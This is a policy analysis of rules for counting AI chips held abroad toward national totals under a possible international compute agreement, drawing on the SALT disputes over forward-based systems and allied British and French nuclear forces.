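# Attributing AI chips held abroad to national accounts

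## What it means to count a chip toward a country

AI chips are processors built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The most capable systems need thousands of these chips working together in data centers, and only a few companies can make the chips. Some researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would track or restrict AI chips, roughly as arms control treaties restrict missiles. An agreement that capped each country's total number of chips would need an attribution rule to determine which country each chip counts toward.

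For many chips, the choice of rule makes no difference. A chip in Texas that one American company owns and another uses is American under any rule. The choice matters when a chip's location, owner and user point to different countries, as they often do in this industry. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated that American companies run 48 percent, by investment value, of a sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States. Customers can also be far from the chips they use, because they need only an account and a network connection.

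No international limit on AI chips is in force as of December 2026, and none looks close. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits the number of chips. Trump also opposed global AI rules at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Campbell had already judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, 2026).

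If countries ever negotiated a limit, the counting method would probably be among the harder issues. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Whether a given pair of ceilings would do that depends partly on how the parties count chips. If chips count toward the country where they are located, the American total excludes American-owned chips in Europe and the Gulf, so American companies can own more chips under the same ceiling than if chips counted toward the parent company's home country.

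### One data center and its parties

Suppose a data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the host state, has computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia, an American company, is the chip designer. An Irish company is the legal owner of the chips. An American cloud company, which rents out computing power over the internet, owns all the shares of the Irish company. No other company controls the cloud company, so it is the ultimate parent. An Emirati property firm, the landlord, owns the building and supplies floor space and electricity. A French AI company, the customer, rents the computing power to train its models.

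The operator keeps the machines running. In the example, the American cloud company does this with its own engineers, but it could hire a local contractor. Richardson and colleagues use the term more broadly. They counted a company as an operator if it either ran a data center's operations or provided cloud services, and their starting list includes both Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and Equinix, whose main business is renting space for other companies' machines. This broad definition suited their purpose of finding companies through which a government could regulate a facility. In a treaty, it would cause trouble because two companies from different countries could both be the operator of the same chips.

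The designer's nationality is a poor basis for attributing chips to a country. Nvidia, a US company, designs the vast majority of AI chips, so counting by designer would assign most of the world's stock to the United States, including chips that no American can access.

### Units of computing power

Because chips differ in speed, proposals tend to count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction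 from AI.

TPP is the measure of chip performance in US export rules. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, excluding the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. It is doubled because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. For an H100, the score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's score from rising just because the chip works with shorter, less precise numbers.

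The Emirati data center thus has a TPP of about 1.58 billion. It could reach that total without any H100s, for example with 50,000 chips that each have a TPP of 31,648 and so count as two H100s. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the chips in the example would cost about $3 billion.

The unit measures speed, but the draft treaty limits the total number of operations in a training run, the calculation that produces an AI model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations. On their assumption of 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's top speed, sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach that figure, and the 100,000 in the example would take less than three hours.

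H100-equivalents leave out some things that matter in AI training, such as how fast a chip can read its memory. Scher and colleagues accept this because they judge that operations per second matter more.

### Four attribution rules

Each of the four rules settles the count by a different fact about the chip.

| Attribution rule | A chip counts toward | In the example | What would change the answer |
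|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | the state of its legal owner's registration | Ireland | a sale, or a transfer to another subsidiary |
| Host rule | the state on whose territory it stands | UAE | shipping the chip abroad |
| Controller rule | the state where the owner's ultimate parent has its headquarters | United States | a takeover, or a move of headquarters |
| User rule | the home state of the company that uses its computing power | France | a new customer |

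The chips in this one building could therefore plausibly be counted toward any of four countries. Ireland is perhaps the strangest choice, since nobody there need ever have seen the chips, but the Irish company can sell them and its ownership is on record. The UAE can send inspectors or police to the building. The United States is home to the company whose board decides how many chips to buy and where to put them. France is home to the company that gets the AI model.

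The rules also differ in how long a chip stays attributed to the same country. Shipping 100,000 chips to another country takes planning and leaves traces, while transferring their ownership from an Irish subsidiary to a Dutch one takes some paperwork. Under the user rule, national totals would change with rental contracts, which may last for years or for an hour. These differences give companies and governments reasons to rearrange their holdings to suit whichever rule applies.

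The user rule is also hard to apply when a cloud company serves a thousand customers from one building, because somebody would have to divide the chips among them. The rule needs a stopping point too. If the French company sells a chatbot to German hospitals, the computing power in some sense serves Germans, but under the definition here the count stops at the company that runs its software on the chips.

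### Who controls the chips

The controller rule depends on corporate control, which is a parent company's power to appoint a subsidiary's directors and decide what the subsidiary buys and sells. This differs from operational control, the practical power to run, reassign or switch off chips, which someone other than the owner may hold.

In the example, the American parent has corporate control, but operational control is divided among several parties. The French customer chooses which programs run. The cloud company's engineers can suspend the customer's account, the landlord can cut the electricity, and Emirati officials can enter the building. If the cloud company leased whole machines to the French company for five years and gave up its own administrative access, most of the day-to-day control would pass to France, but the controller rule would still count the chips toward the United States.

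Operational control can pass to a state that none of the four rules selects. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a possible means of verification. The treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, could then disable chips if it could not confirm compliance. They also mention an option outside their draft, "mutual killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. If the Emirati building came under such a scheme, China would hold a veto over 100,000 H100-equivalents that count toward Ireland, the UAE, the United States or France, depending on the rule.

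A large stock of chips is dangerous or valuable because it can be used, and operational control comes closest to capturing the ability to use it. But several parties can share that control at once, and it can change within minutes, so a count based on it would give no stable answer to whose chip it is. The four rules use facts that are easier to establish but only loosely connected to who can do what with the chips.

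Law has a similar problem in determining which government may regulate a data center. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory, or conduct with substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues apply both principles to data centers and conclude that the host country, the operator's home country and the country of the users whose data is stored there may all claim jurisdiction over the same facility. They add that a government with a claim may still lack control, because its ability to obtain data or restrict the use of chips depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The host rule follows the territorial principle, while the other three rules apply the nationality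 principle to different companies. That principle alone does not settle whether the count should follow the nationality of the Irish subsidiary, its American parent or the French customer.

### When states mix the rules

It is normal for two governments to regulate the same company, and courts and diplomats deal with any conflicts between their orders. Overlap is more of a problem in national totals, because they are supposed to add up to the global total.

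Suppose the UAE reports its chips under the host rule and the United States reports under the controller rule. Both count the same building's 100,000 H100-equivalents, so their totals together include 200,000. Now suppose instead that the UAE and France use the owner rule, while Ireland and the United States use the host rule. The UAE and France leave the chips out because an Irish company owns them, and Ireland and the United States leave them out because they are in the UAE. All four declarations are accurate, but none includes the chips.

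Four states that each choose one of four rules can combine their choices in 256 ways. Exactly one state counts the building in 108 of these, no state does in 81, and at least two do in the remaining 67. States would not choose at random. A government close to its ceiling would prefer whichever rule kept the most chips off its own total, and if all four did so for this building, none would count it. When estimating a rival's total, the same governments would prefer whichever rule added the most chips to it.

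A common rule removes this problem only if it assigns every chip to exactly one country. A joint venture owned equally by an American and an Emirati company has no single ultimate parent, so the controller rule would need a tiebreaker.

The American AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 considered both where chips went and the nationality of the company that had them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how the rule capped chip exports to a middle tier of countries and also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

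### What published proposals contain

Proposals for agreements on computing power focus far more on finding chips than on assigning them to countries. The draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest example. Its Article V applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. The chips may be in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work jointly over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough. Within 120 days, each party must place all such clusters "within their jurisdiction" in declared facilities that are open to monitoring.

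Article II defines twenty terms but not "jurisdiction". If jurisdiction means territory, the UAE would declare the 100,000 H100-equivalents, but if it follows nationality, the duty might fall on the United States, Ireland or both. Other passages support the territorial reading. The appendix on locating chips refers to clusters within a country's borders, and a state that withdraws from the treaty must remove its clusters "from its territory" or make them permanently inoperable. Yet Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction could extend beyond the border, and the commentary on Article V discusses ways to track down "chips owned domestically". The territorial reading is the most natural, but a government with a reason to dispute it could find support in the text. The definition of a cluster adds a small complication, since chips on both sides of a border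 could form one cluster if they work together over a network.

The register of chips is also suited to counting by host state. Parties must report the location, type and quantity of their chips, the connections between them and, where available, serial numbers, and must update this information at least every 90 days. They are not required to report the owner, the parent company or the customer. An official could use the register to work out a total for each host state almost immediately, but would need more information to work out a total under any of the other rules.

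Scher and colleagues deliberately separate a chip's location from its ownership and use. Private companies would keep their chips, but owners of smaller collections might have to move them into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. States outside the treaty generally could not buy chips, but the trade provisions would not stop them from renting computing power inside a member state, under monitoring. If there were a national ceiling, the user rule would count that rented power toward a state that never accepted a ceiling. The commentary also raises the possibility of moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's state left the treaty. Under the host rule, American and Chinese chips would then count toward the totals of whichever countries agreed to house them.

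These gaps matter little in the current draft, because it limits training runs, not the number of chips per country. Inspectors have to know where a machine is and what it is doing. If two governments both declare it, inspectors can identify the duplicate by its serial number. Which country the machine counts toward matters only once each country has its own maximum. Article VI would let the governing council limit total annual chip production, but it does not divide that production into national shares.

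An earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), comes closer to counting chips by owner. It describes a registry in which data center operators list the chips they own and where those chips are. Each sale requires an entry for the new owner. The registry would therefore supply the facts for both the owner rule and the host rule. However, its purpose is to locate chips, and Scher and Thiergart write that the benefit of concentrating chips in fewer places depends mainly on where they are, "rather than who owns them or uses them".

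Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI systems. This condition resembles the host rule because it applies to the importing state. But the domestic regulation Belfield proposes covers systems trained within a state's territory "or by companies headquartered in its territory", and he describes an American duty to report large foreign computing jobs in data centers that US companies own. The French company's training run in the Emirates could therefore come under the authority of the UAE because of its location, France because of the company's headquarters, and the United States because of the data center's owner. This overlap is useful for safety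 regulation because it leaves fewer gaps, but using the same "or" in a formula for national totals would produce double counting.

A more recent proposal avoids national totals but raises the same counting question for companies. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government regulate how AI companies divide their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70 percent to run models for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. They hope such domestic rules could later grow into international ones. Applying these percentages requires a total for each company, which depends on whether it includes chips the company rents from others or rents out. If an American AI company took over the French company's lease, the same 100,000 H100-equivalents could enter its total, the cloud company's total, or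 both.

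## American weapons based near the Soviet Union: the SALT dispute over forward-based systems

Negotiators had to decide how to count military equipment abroad long before anyone proposed limits on AI chips. From 1969 to 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union held the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on their long-range nuclear weapons. One of the longest disputes was over forward-based systems, the American nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles in or near Europe and Asia that could reach Soviet territory. The Soviet Union wanted to count them toward the American total, and the United States wanted to leave them out.

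The talks opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the early discussions revealed wide differences over which weapons were "strategic", the only kind SALT was meant to cover. The first round ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defenses and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The second round, SALT II, produced a treaty that President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979. Carter's administration recalled the treaty from the Senate after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents on SALT II.

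### Two definitions of a strategic weapon

The Soviet side used a capability definition, under which a weapon is strategic if it can strike the other side's homeland, wherever it is launched from. Its argument was roughly that the talks were supposed to give both countries equal security, and a bomb does the same damage whether the aircraft took off from a nearby base or from Nebraska. American fighter-bombers in Europe and on aircraft carriers could reach the Soviet Union, while Soviet aircraft and missiles of similar range could not reach the United States because the Soviet Union had no comparable bases nearby. Moscow argued that equal limits on intercontinental weapons alone would therefore leave Soviet territory under the greater threat, so it wanted the forward-based systems counted or some compensation for them.

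The United States preferred to define SALT's scope by range, so that it covered only intercontinental weapons. The Interim Agreement applied this test to land-based missiles. The two sides defined an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) as one that can fly farther than the shortest distance from the northeastern edge of the continental United States to the northwestern edge of the Soviet mainland (NTI, *Interim Agreement*). The SALT II treaty gives that distance as 5,500 kilometers (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

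The range test favored the side with bases near the other's territory, even though the same distance applied to both. A missile with a range of 3,000 kilometers would not count toward the limit, and in the 1970s only the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries within that distance of the other superpower.

American negotiators reasonably replied that the capability definition was lopsided too, because it left out the Soviet intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. According to Russian Life (2007), they held that forward-based forces existed to counter those missiles and Soviet medium-range aircraft, and that accepting the Soviet definition would have compromised commitments to allies. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* also gives a geographical reason for the difference, which is that the United States had promised to defend distant countries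 such as Japan, while the Soviet Union's allies were its near neighbors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a report critical of the talks, mentions the further American argument that the forward-based aircraft balanced the larger conventional forces of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

None of this disproved the Soviet claim that the aircraft could hit Soviet cities. The underlying dispute was over whose safety the agreement should equalize. If only Soviet and American territory mattered, the Soviet definition of "strategic" was the natural one, but a West German had good reason to consider a missile aimed at Hamburg strategic.

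Neither definition covered everything in the eventual agreements. The Interim Agreement counted modern submarine-launched missiles regardless of their range or the type of submarine carrying them. It therefore counted an American missile submarine operating from Spain toward the American total, but not an American fighter-bomber in West Germany.

### The aircraft and bases in dispute

Soviet demands grew during 1970. The Soviet delegation first urged the Americans to take forward-based systems into account, then asked for compensation, and finally asked for both compensation and limits. The Verification Panel, a committee of senior American officials led by President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, met on December 8 to consider a reply. Its minutes, the CIA's *Verification Panel Meeting* (1970), show that the officials struggled to name the weapons. They tried "non-limited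 nuclear systems" until Kissinger pointed out that the name would no longer fit any system they agreed to limit.

They also struggled to say how many aircraft were at issue, because many could carry either conventional or nuclear bombs. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, said that only about 100 of several hundred such aircraft might be dedicated to nuclear use. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that the others could switch to nuclear weapons in about an hour. The count could thus be several times larger if it included every aircraft capable of nuclear use rather than only those currently assigned to it.

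Kissinger called the Soviet concern "not a frivolous one" and asked his colleagues to suppose that the United States sent 200 F-111 long-range fighter-bombers to Europe. Packard was willing to hold the number of aircraft steady but wanted to keep the option of replacing older F-4s with F-111s, which would have increased the force's reach. The American delegation in Helsinki had recommended a promise not to add forward-based weapons except in response to Soviet increases, but the panel rejected this. Moorer warned that if the United States began to give way, the Russians would argue over every carrier entering the Mediterranean.

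The dispute covered bases as well as aircraft. In *SALT II*, an official Defense Department history, forward-based systems include the bombers and missiles assigned to NATO and the American submarine bases at Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain.

In March 1974, Brezhnev tried to settle the dispute by showing Kissinger a map of the areas American weapons could reach, which extended as far as Baku and Tashkent, according to the American minutes of their Moscow meeting (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation*, March 1974). More than half of the European part of the Soviet Union lay within range. Brezhnev reminded Kissinger that the Americans themselves had said the agreement should cover each side's missiles that could reach the other. Kissinger noticed that one line on the map marked the reach of submarines, which the Interim Agreement already counted, so adding everything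 on the map to the American total would have counted them twice. This objection did not apply to the aircraft, which Kissinger went on to call a separate problem.

### The ceilings of 1972

The Interim Agreement left forward-based systems out but gave the Soviet Union higher ceilings.

| Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 710 | 950 |
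| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The submarine figures come from the agreement's protocol. The agreement prohibited new ICBM construction without setting a number, so the ICBM figures are the resulting totals given in the Defense Department's history. Adding the rows together would overstate what each side could have, because the United States could exceed 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union 740, only by retiring the same number of older launchers. If all the retired launchers were land-based, the combined totals would stay at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, a difference of 648.

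Several things help explain that difference. The Defense Department's history attributes it to American technology: more warheads, more accurate missiles, and multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile attack several targets. The agreement also left out long-range bombers. The United States had about 400 of these and the Soviet Union about 140, according to the Heritage Foundation. The higher Soviet ceilings also allowed for construction already under way and for the American advantage in forward bases.

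The two governments never agreed on how much of the gap the bases explained. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said in a unilateral statement, which also dealt with the submarines of NATO allies, that the submarine ceilings "only partially" compensated for the imbalance in how the two countries could deploy their submarines. He wanted later talks to eliminate the American submarine bases abroad. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, formally rejected the reasoning. Two years later, Kissinger asked Brezhnev, "What seven?", and Brezhnev replied that the Soviet Union had received seven extra submarines "to compensate for the geographical factor".

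American critics saw the unequal ceilings as a defeat. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American notes, includes the complaint that the agreement ratified Soviet superiority and left only forward-based systems and allied forces to bargain with. Several senators objected to the higher Soviet numbers, and the Senate approved the agreement only with a demand that future ones set roughly equal limits.

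### Equal totals at Vladivostok

The American delegation therefore began SALT II with instructions to seek equality in the main intercontinental forces and to discuss forward-based systems only afterwards. According to the Defense Department's history, American officials estimated that the United States had about 2,200 launchers and heavy bombers and the Soviet Union about 2,500. Including the bombers had reduced the gap from 648 to about 300.

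In October 1974, Brezhnev offered Kissinger, by then secretary of state, ceilings of 2,000 for the United States and 2,400 for the Soviet Union. The Reagan Library's declassified *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* reports that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that these totals compensate the Soviet Union for forward-based systems and for British and French weapons. Kissinger called such a large difference impossible without an offsetting American advantage elsewhere. The next day Brezhnev raised the American figure to 2,200.

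President Gerald Ford met Brezhnev near Vladivostok on November 23. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day, Brezhnev offered each side 2,400 launchers if Ford promised in a separate letter not to build the last 200. Kissinger replied that a letter might not bind Ford's successor and would be politically dangerous. The Americans instead proposed that the Soviet Union could have 200 more launchers, and the United States more missiles with MIRVs, until the end of 1983, when both advantages would end.

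Brezhnev asked Kissinger about keeping both differences for the whole period. Kissinger said that he would personally prefer it on strategic grounds. To reach 2,400 launchers, the United States would have to keep aging B-52 bombers and Polaris submarines in service, and the last 200 launchers would be of little use against the Soviet Union. But he and Ford thought that Congress and the public would not accept unequal numbers. Gromyko answered that Soviet leaders also had a public to face, which would ask about the American bases in Europe, the fleet in the Mediterranean, and the British and French weapons.

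Ford replied that, as he understood it, the two sides had already agreed to leave forward-based systems out. He nevertheless offered to give up the submarine base at Rota in 1984. Brezhnev left the room, then returned and proposed equal limits at every stage of 2,400 launchers and 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each side. This proposal became the Vladivostok accord, the basis of the SALT II treaty.

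The Reagan Library's study calls the Soviet decision to drop the demand on forward-based systems a significant concession. Brezhnev made the concession as a bargaining move and had not changed his mind about the weapons. Earlier in the same meeting he had complained that they "should be taken into account". Ford won the concession with an argument about American politics that had little to do with which weapons could reach which country.

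### How the question came back

The Soviet Backfire, a supersonic bomber that entered service in 1974, soon raised the same question in reverse. The Soviet Union described it as a medium-range bomber outside the Vladivostok limits. American critics replied that it could reach the United States if it refueled in the air, started from an Arctic base, or flew one way and landed in a third country. The Heritage Foundation's report gives estimates of its range from 3,500 to 6,000 miles. Croker (2012) describes the Backfire as a source of disagreement from Vladivostok to the 1979 signing in Vienna, although it was not among the major issues militarily.

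The two governments had largely swapped arguments, with Washington now emphasizing what an aircraft could do from a suitable base and Moscow emphasizing the aircraft's normal range and role. According to the Heritage Foundation, many observers believed that the Ford administration provisionally exempted the Backfire in 1975 to persuade Moscow to drop its claims about American nuclear-capable aircraft. Brezhnev had already set those claims aside at Vladivostok, so such a trade may have served mainly to keep Moscow from reviving them.

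Forward-based systems returned to the negotiations with the cruise missile, a pilotless weapon that flies like an aircraft and can be launched from land, sea or air. Robert O'Neill, introducing a monograph by Huisken, writes that cruise missiles helped to widen the negotiations to long-range nuclear weapons in the "gray area" between strategic and battlefield arms. Forward-based systems had been in that gray area from the start.

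### Chips do not have a range

Nobody in SALT doubted that the forward-based systems were American. The Soviet proposals would have counted an F-4 in West Germany toward the American total rather than West Germany's. SALT is therefore little help in choosing among the owner, host, controller and user rules. It is more useful for showing what happens when one side's equipment abroad is not counted.

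A host rule would leave American-owned chips in Europe and the Gulf out of the American total. China could then argue, much as the Soviet Union did about nuclear weapons, that equal ceilings would conceal unequal computing power.

The argument would be stronger for chips than for aircraft. An F-4 in Kansas could not bomb Baku, but moving it to West Germany made it a threat to the Soviet Union. A chip does the same calculations in Texas and in Abu Dhabi, and an engineer in California can use it in either place. Chips have no equivalent of the 5,500-kilometer line, beyond which a machine becomes useful to its owner. The distance between chips does matter, because a large training run needs fast connections among them, which is a reason to count clusters differently from scattered chips, wherever they are.

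An offer like Ford's to close Rota would also make little sense for chips. Giving up the base would have moved American submarines farther from Soviet waters, but closing an American data center in the Emirates and shipping its chips to Texas would not change American computing power. Under a host rule, it would raise the American total.

Location affects how secure the owner's access is. The United States could fly its aircraft home from an ally within hours, but a cloud company could not remove 100,000 chips that quickly, and the host country's police could enter the data center first. The United States might therefore argue that a chip abroad should count for less than one at home, and China would presumably answer that the chip abroad is fully usable today.

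However, the Soviet capability definition could not serve as a rule for attributing chips to countries. An F-4 belonged to one air force, but companies from dozens of countries may be able to rent the same chip, and counting it toward each of those countries would put it in dozens of national totals. The parties to an agreement could use capability to decide which chips it covers, but they would still need a rule for assigning each chip to a country.

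The exchange between Packard and Moorer bears on which chips to count. A data center can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model, much as an aircraft could switch from conventional to nuclear bombs. A count in H100-equivalents includes chips regardless of their current use, which avoids that argument but also brings in a great many chips that do ordinary commercial work.

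The Backfire dispute also suggests that neither government would consistently defend one principle. The United States might want to ignore American-owned chips abroad while counting chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. China would have the opposite incentive.

### Compensation through unequal ceilings

If chips abroad stayed outside the count, the parties could try to compensate for them with unequal ceilings. Suppose the United States and China each have a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents at home. American companies control another 4 million abroad, Chinese companies control another 1 million abroad, and the host countries have no ceilings. If each country reached its ceiling, the United States would control 14 million in total and China would control 11 million. Raising China's ceiling to 13 million would bring both totals to 14 million. Lowering the American ceiling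 to 7 million would bring both to 11 million.

Raising China's ceiling would allow 3 million more chips worldwide, which is a problem if the agreement is meant to restrain AI. The Vladivostok accord had a similar fault. Its common total of 2,400 was about 200 above the existing American force and gave the United States a reason to keep old weapons.

Lowering the American ceiling would avoid this but would be hard to defend in Washington. Ford would not accept a lasting limit of 2,200 against 2,400, even though his secretary of state saw little military value in the extra 200. A limit of 7 million against 10 million would look far worse, and the 4 million chips that justified it would not appear in the official totals. Giving the United States an offsetting advantage might help, as in the proposed exchange of launchers for MIRVs. For example, the United States might accept fewer chips at home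 in return for a higher limit on the size of its largest cluster.

Any fixed compensation would also go out of date. If American companies added 2 million H100-equivalents abroad, China would need a ceiling of 15 million instead of 13 million to stay level. Kissinger had the same worry about 200 more F-111s, but the AI industry can expand much faster than an air force. The parties could freeze the number of chips abroad, much as the American delegation wanted to freeze aircraft in 1970, but then each new data center could cause the kind of quarrel that Moorer expected over carriers. They could instead revise the ceilings every year, but they would need reliable figures on who controlled which chips abroad, and with those figures they could apply the controller rule directly.

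Unequal ceilings have the diplomatic advantage that the parties need not agree on the reason for them. In 1972, Moscow could treat part of its higher allowance as compensation for geography, while Washington denied having given any. That was good enough for a five-year freeze on missiles that took years to build. It would work less well for chips, because governments that disagreed about the purpose of the extra allowance would have no agreed way to adjust it as the number of chips abroad changed.

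## British and French nuclear forces: whether an ally's weapons count

Besides the American forward-based systems, the Soviet Union wanted the talks to take account of third-country forces. In practice this meant the nuclear weapons of Britain and France, American allies that were not parties to the talks. The equivalent for chips would be computing power that a British company owns, keeps in Britain and uses itself. All four attribution rules would count it toward Britain, but China might want it in the American total.

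### The Soviet statement of May 1972

On May 17, 1972, nine days before the Interim Agreement was signed, Vladimir Semenov delivered a "Statement of the Soviet Side" on submarines, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I Interim Agreement*. The Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines, with up to 800 launchers, for the United States and its NATO allies together. The United States had 41 of these submarines and 656 of the launchers, leaving nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. If the allies later had more submarines than were in service or under construction at signing, the Soviet Union would have "the right to a corresponding increase" in its own fleet. Gerard Smith replied on May 24 that the United States did not accept the validity of these considerations. Both men repeated their positions on the day of signing.

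The claim is a unilateral assertion, as the government commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* correctly describes it. It does not appear in the eight articles, the protocol or the statements that both delegations initialed. Readers can easily mistake it for a term of the agreement because reference works print it beside the real terms. NTI's summary, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, lists it under "Withdrawal", though it also notes that the United States rejected the claim.

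The protocol limited the Soviet Union to 62 submarines, regardless of how many France built. To exceed that limit lawfully, Moscow would have had to renegotiate or withdraw on six months' notice, so its statement was in effect a warning. The Americans issued a similar statement about mobile ICBMs. After withdrawing their proposal for an explicit ban, they announced that they would consider any deployment of these missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

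Semenov's numbers were also hard to reconcile with the protocol, which let the United States build up to 44 submarines. Adding nine allied submarines makes 53, three more than his joint limit of 50. Either the Americans or their allies would have had to give up three submarines, and he proposed no way to decide which.

### The demand for 162 missiles

In 1977, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. In December 1979, NATO decided to deploy 108 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles starting in late 1983, and to seek limits through negotiation in the meantime. Talks on these intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva on November 30, 1981. President Ronald Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment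 if the Soviet Union eliminated all its intermediate-range missiles.

Moscow wanted British and French weapons counted on NATO's side. A White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1982) describes a Soviet proposal for NATO and the Soviet Union to reduce to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in or intended for Europe, including the British and French ones. On December 21, 1982, the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered a cut in missiles alone, reducing the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from about 250 to about 162, the number of British and French missiles, according to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*.

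The allied missiles alone would have matched the remaining SS-20s, leaving no room for any of the 572 American missiles. A Pentagon official quoted in Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* described the result as "zero missiles for the U.S. and hundreds for them". American officials also objected that the Soviet Union could move SS-20s east and later bring them back. Shultz reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that Andropov had offered in August 1983 to destroy the surplus missiles, which partly met this objection.

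The choice of unit also mattered, because 162 SS-20s with three warheads each would carry 486 warheads. Andropov later seemed willing to discuss warheads instead of missiles, but Time's *Diplomacy* reported no change in his demand to include the British and French forces. The CIA (1983) expected that Moscow might also demand extra Soviet launchers to offset any American cruise missiles deployed in addition to the British and French missiles. On that reasoning, 100 American launchers would have entitled the Soviet Union to 262.

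### The arguments for and against counting them

Soviet officials extended the capability argument from SALT to allied weapons because British and French missiles could also hit Soviet territory and both countries were in the opposing alliance. They maintained that Europe was already in balance if one counted everything on NATO's side and included the SS-20s on the Soviet side.

The demand was also useful for dividing NATO. Barton's *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, a study based on British archives, describes Andropov's offer as an attempt to make the British and French forces look like the main obstacle to a deal. The West German Social Democrats Willy Brandt and Egon Bahr repeated the Soviet call for compensation.

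Britain officially argued that its Polaris submarine missiles did not belong in the INF talks because their purpose was strategic, even though their range was intermediate. The argument was awkward after SALT, in which the Americans had defined strategic land-based missiles by their range. Michael Quinlan, a senior official in the British defense ministry, admitted privately in 1981 that Britain's interest in exclusion was "perhaps rather stronger than our logical case for it".

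The better argument was that Britain and France made their own decisions about their weapons. An American president could neither fire a French missile nor scrap one. If French missiles counted toward an American limit, France could push the United States over it by building a submarine. Britain and France also regarded their comparatively small forces as a last resort for national survival, so they were unwilling to trade any away. President François Mitterrand said it was "useless to dream" that France would reduce its armaments, according to Time's *Communists*.

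However, the weapons still mattered to the Soviet Union despite the separate decisions. Britain had assigned its Polaris submarines to NATO. According to Martins, in *The Euromissile crisis*, British officials argued that a second center of decision made the alliance's deterrent more effective. If they were right, Soviet planners had good reason to count the British force among the weapons they faced.

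Washington's main reply was that the talks were bilateral. That was a sound objection to limiting British forces, because a treaty could not bind Britain if it had not signed. But it did not answer the demand for compensation, which would have let the Soviet Union keep more missiles without requiring anything of Britain. British diplomats saw the difference and wanted protection against both limits and compensation. In September 1981, Lawrence Eagleburger of the State Department assured them that the United States would neither include allied forces nor compensate Moscow for them. As Barton shows, Britain in return publicly supported a zero option that it privately hoped would never happen.

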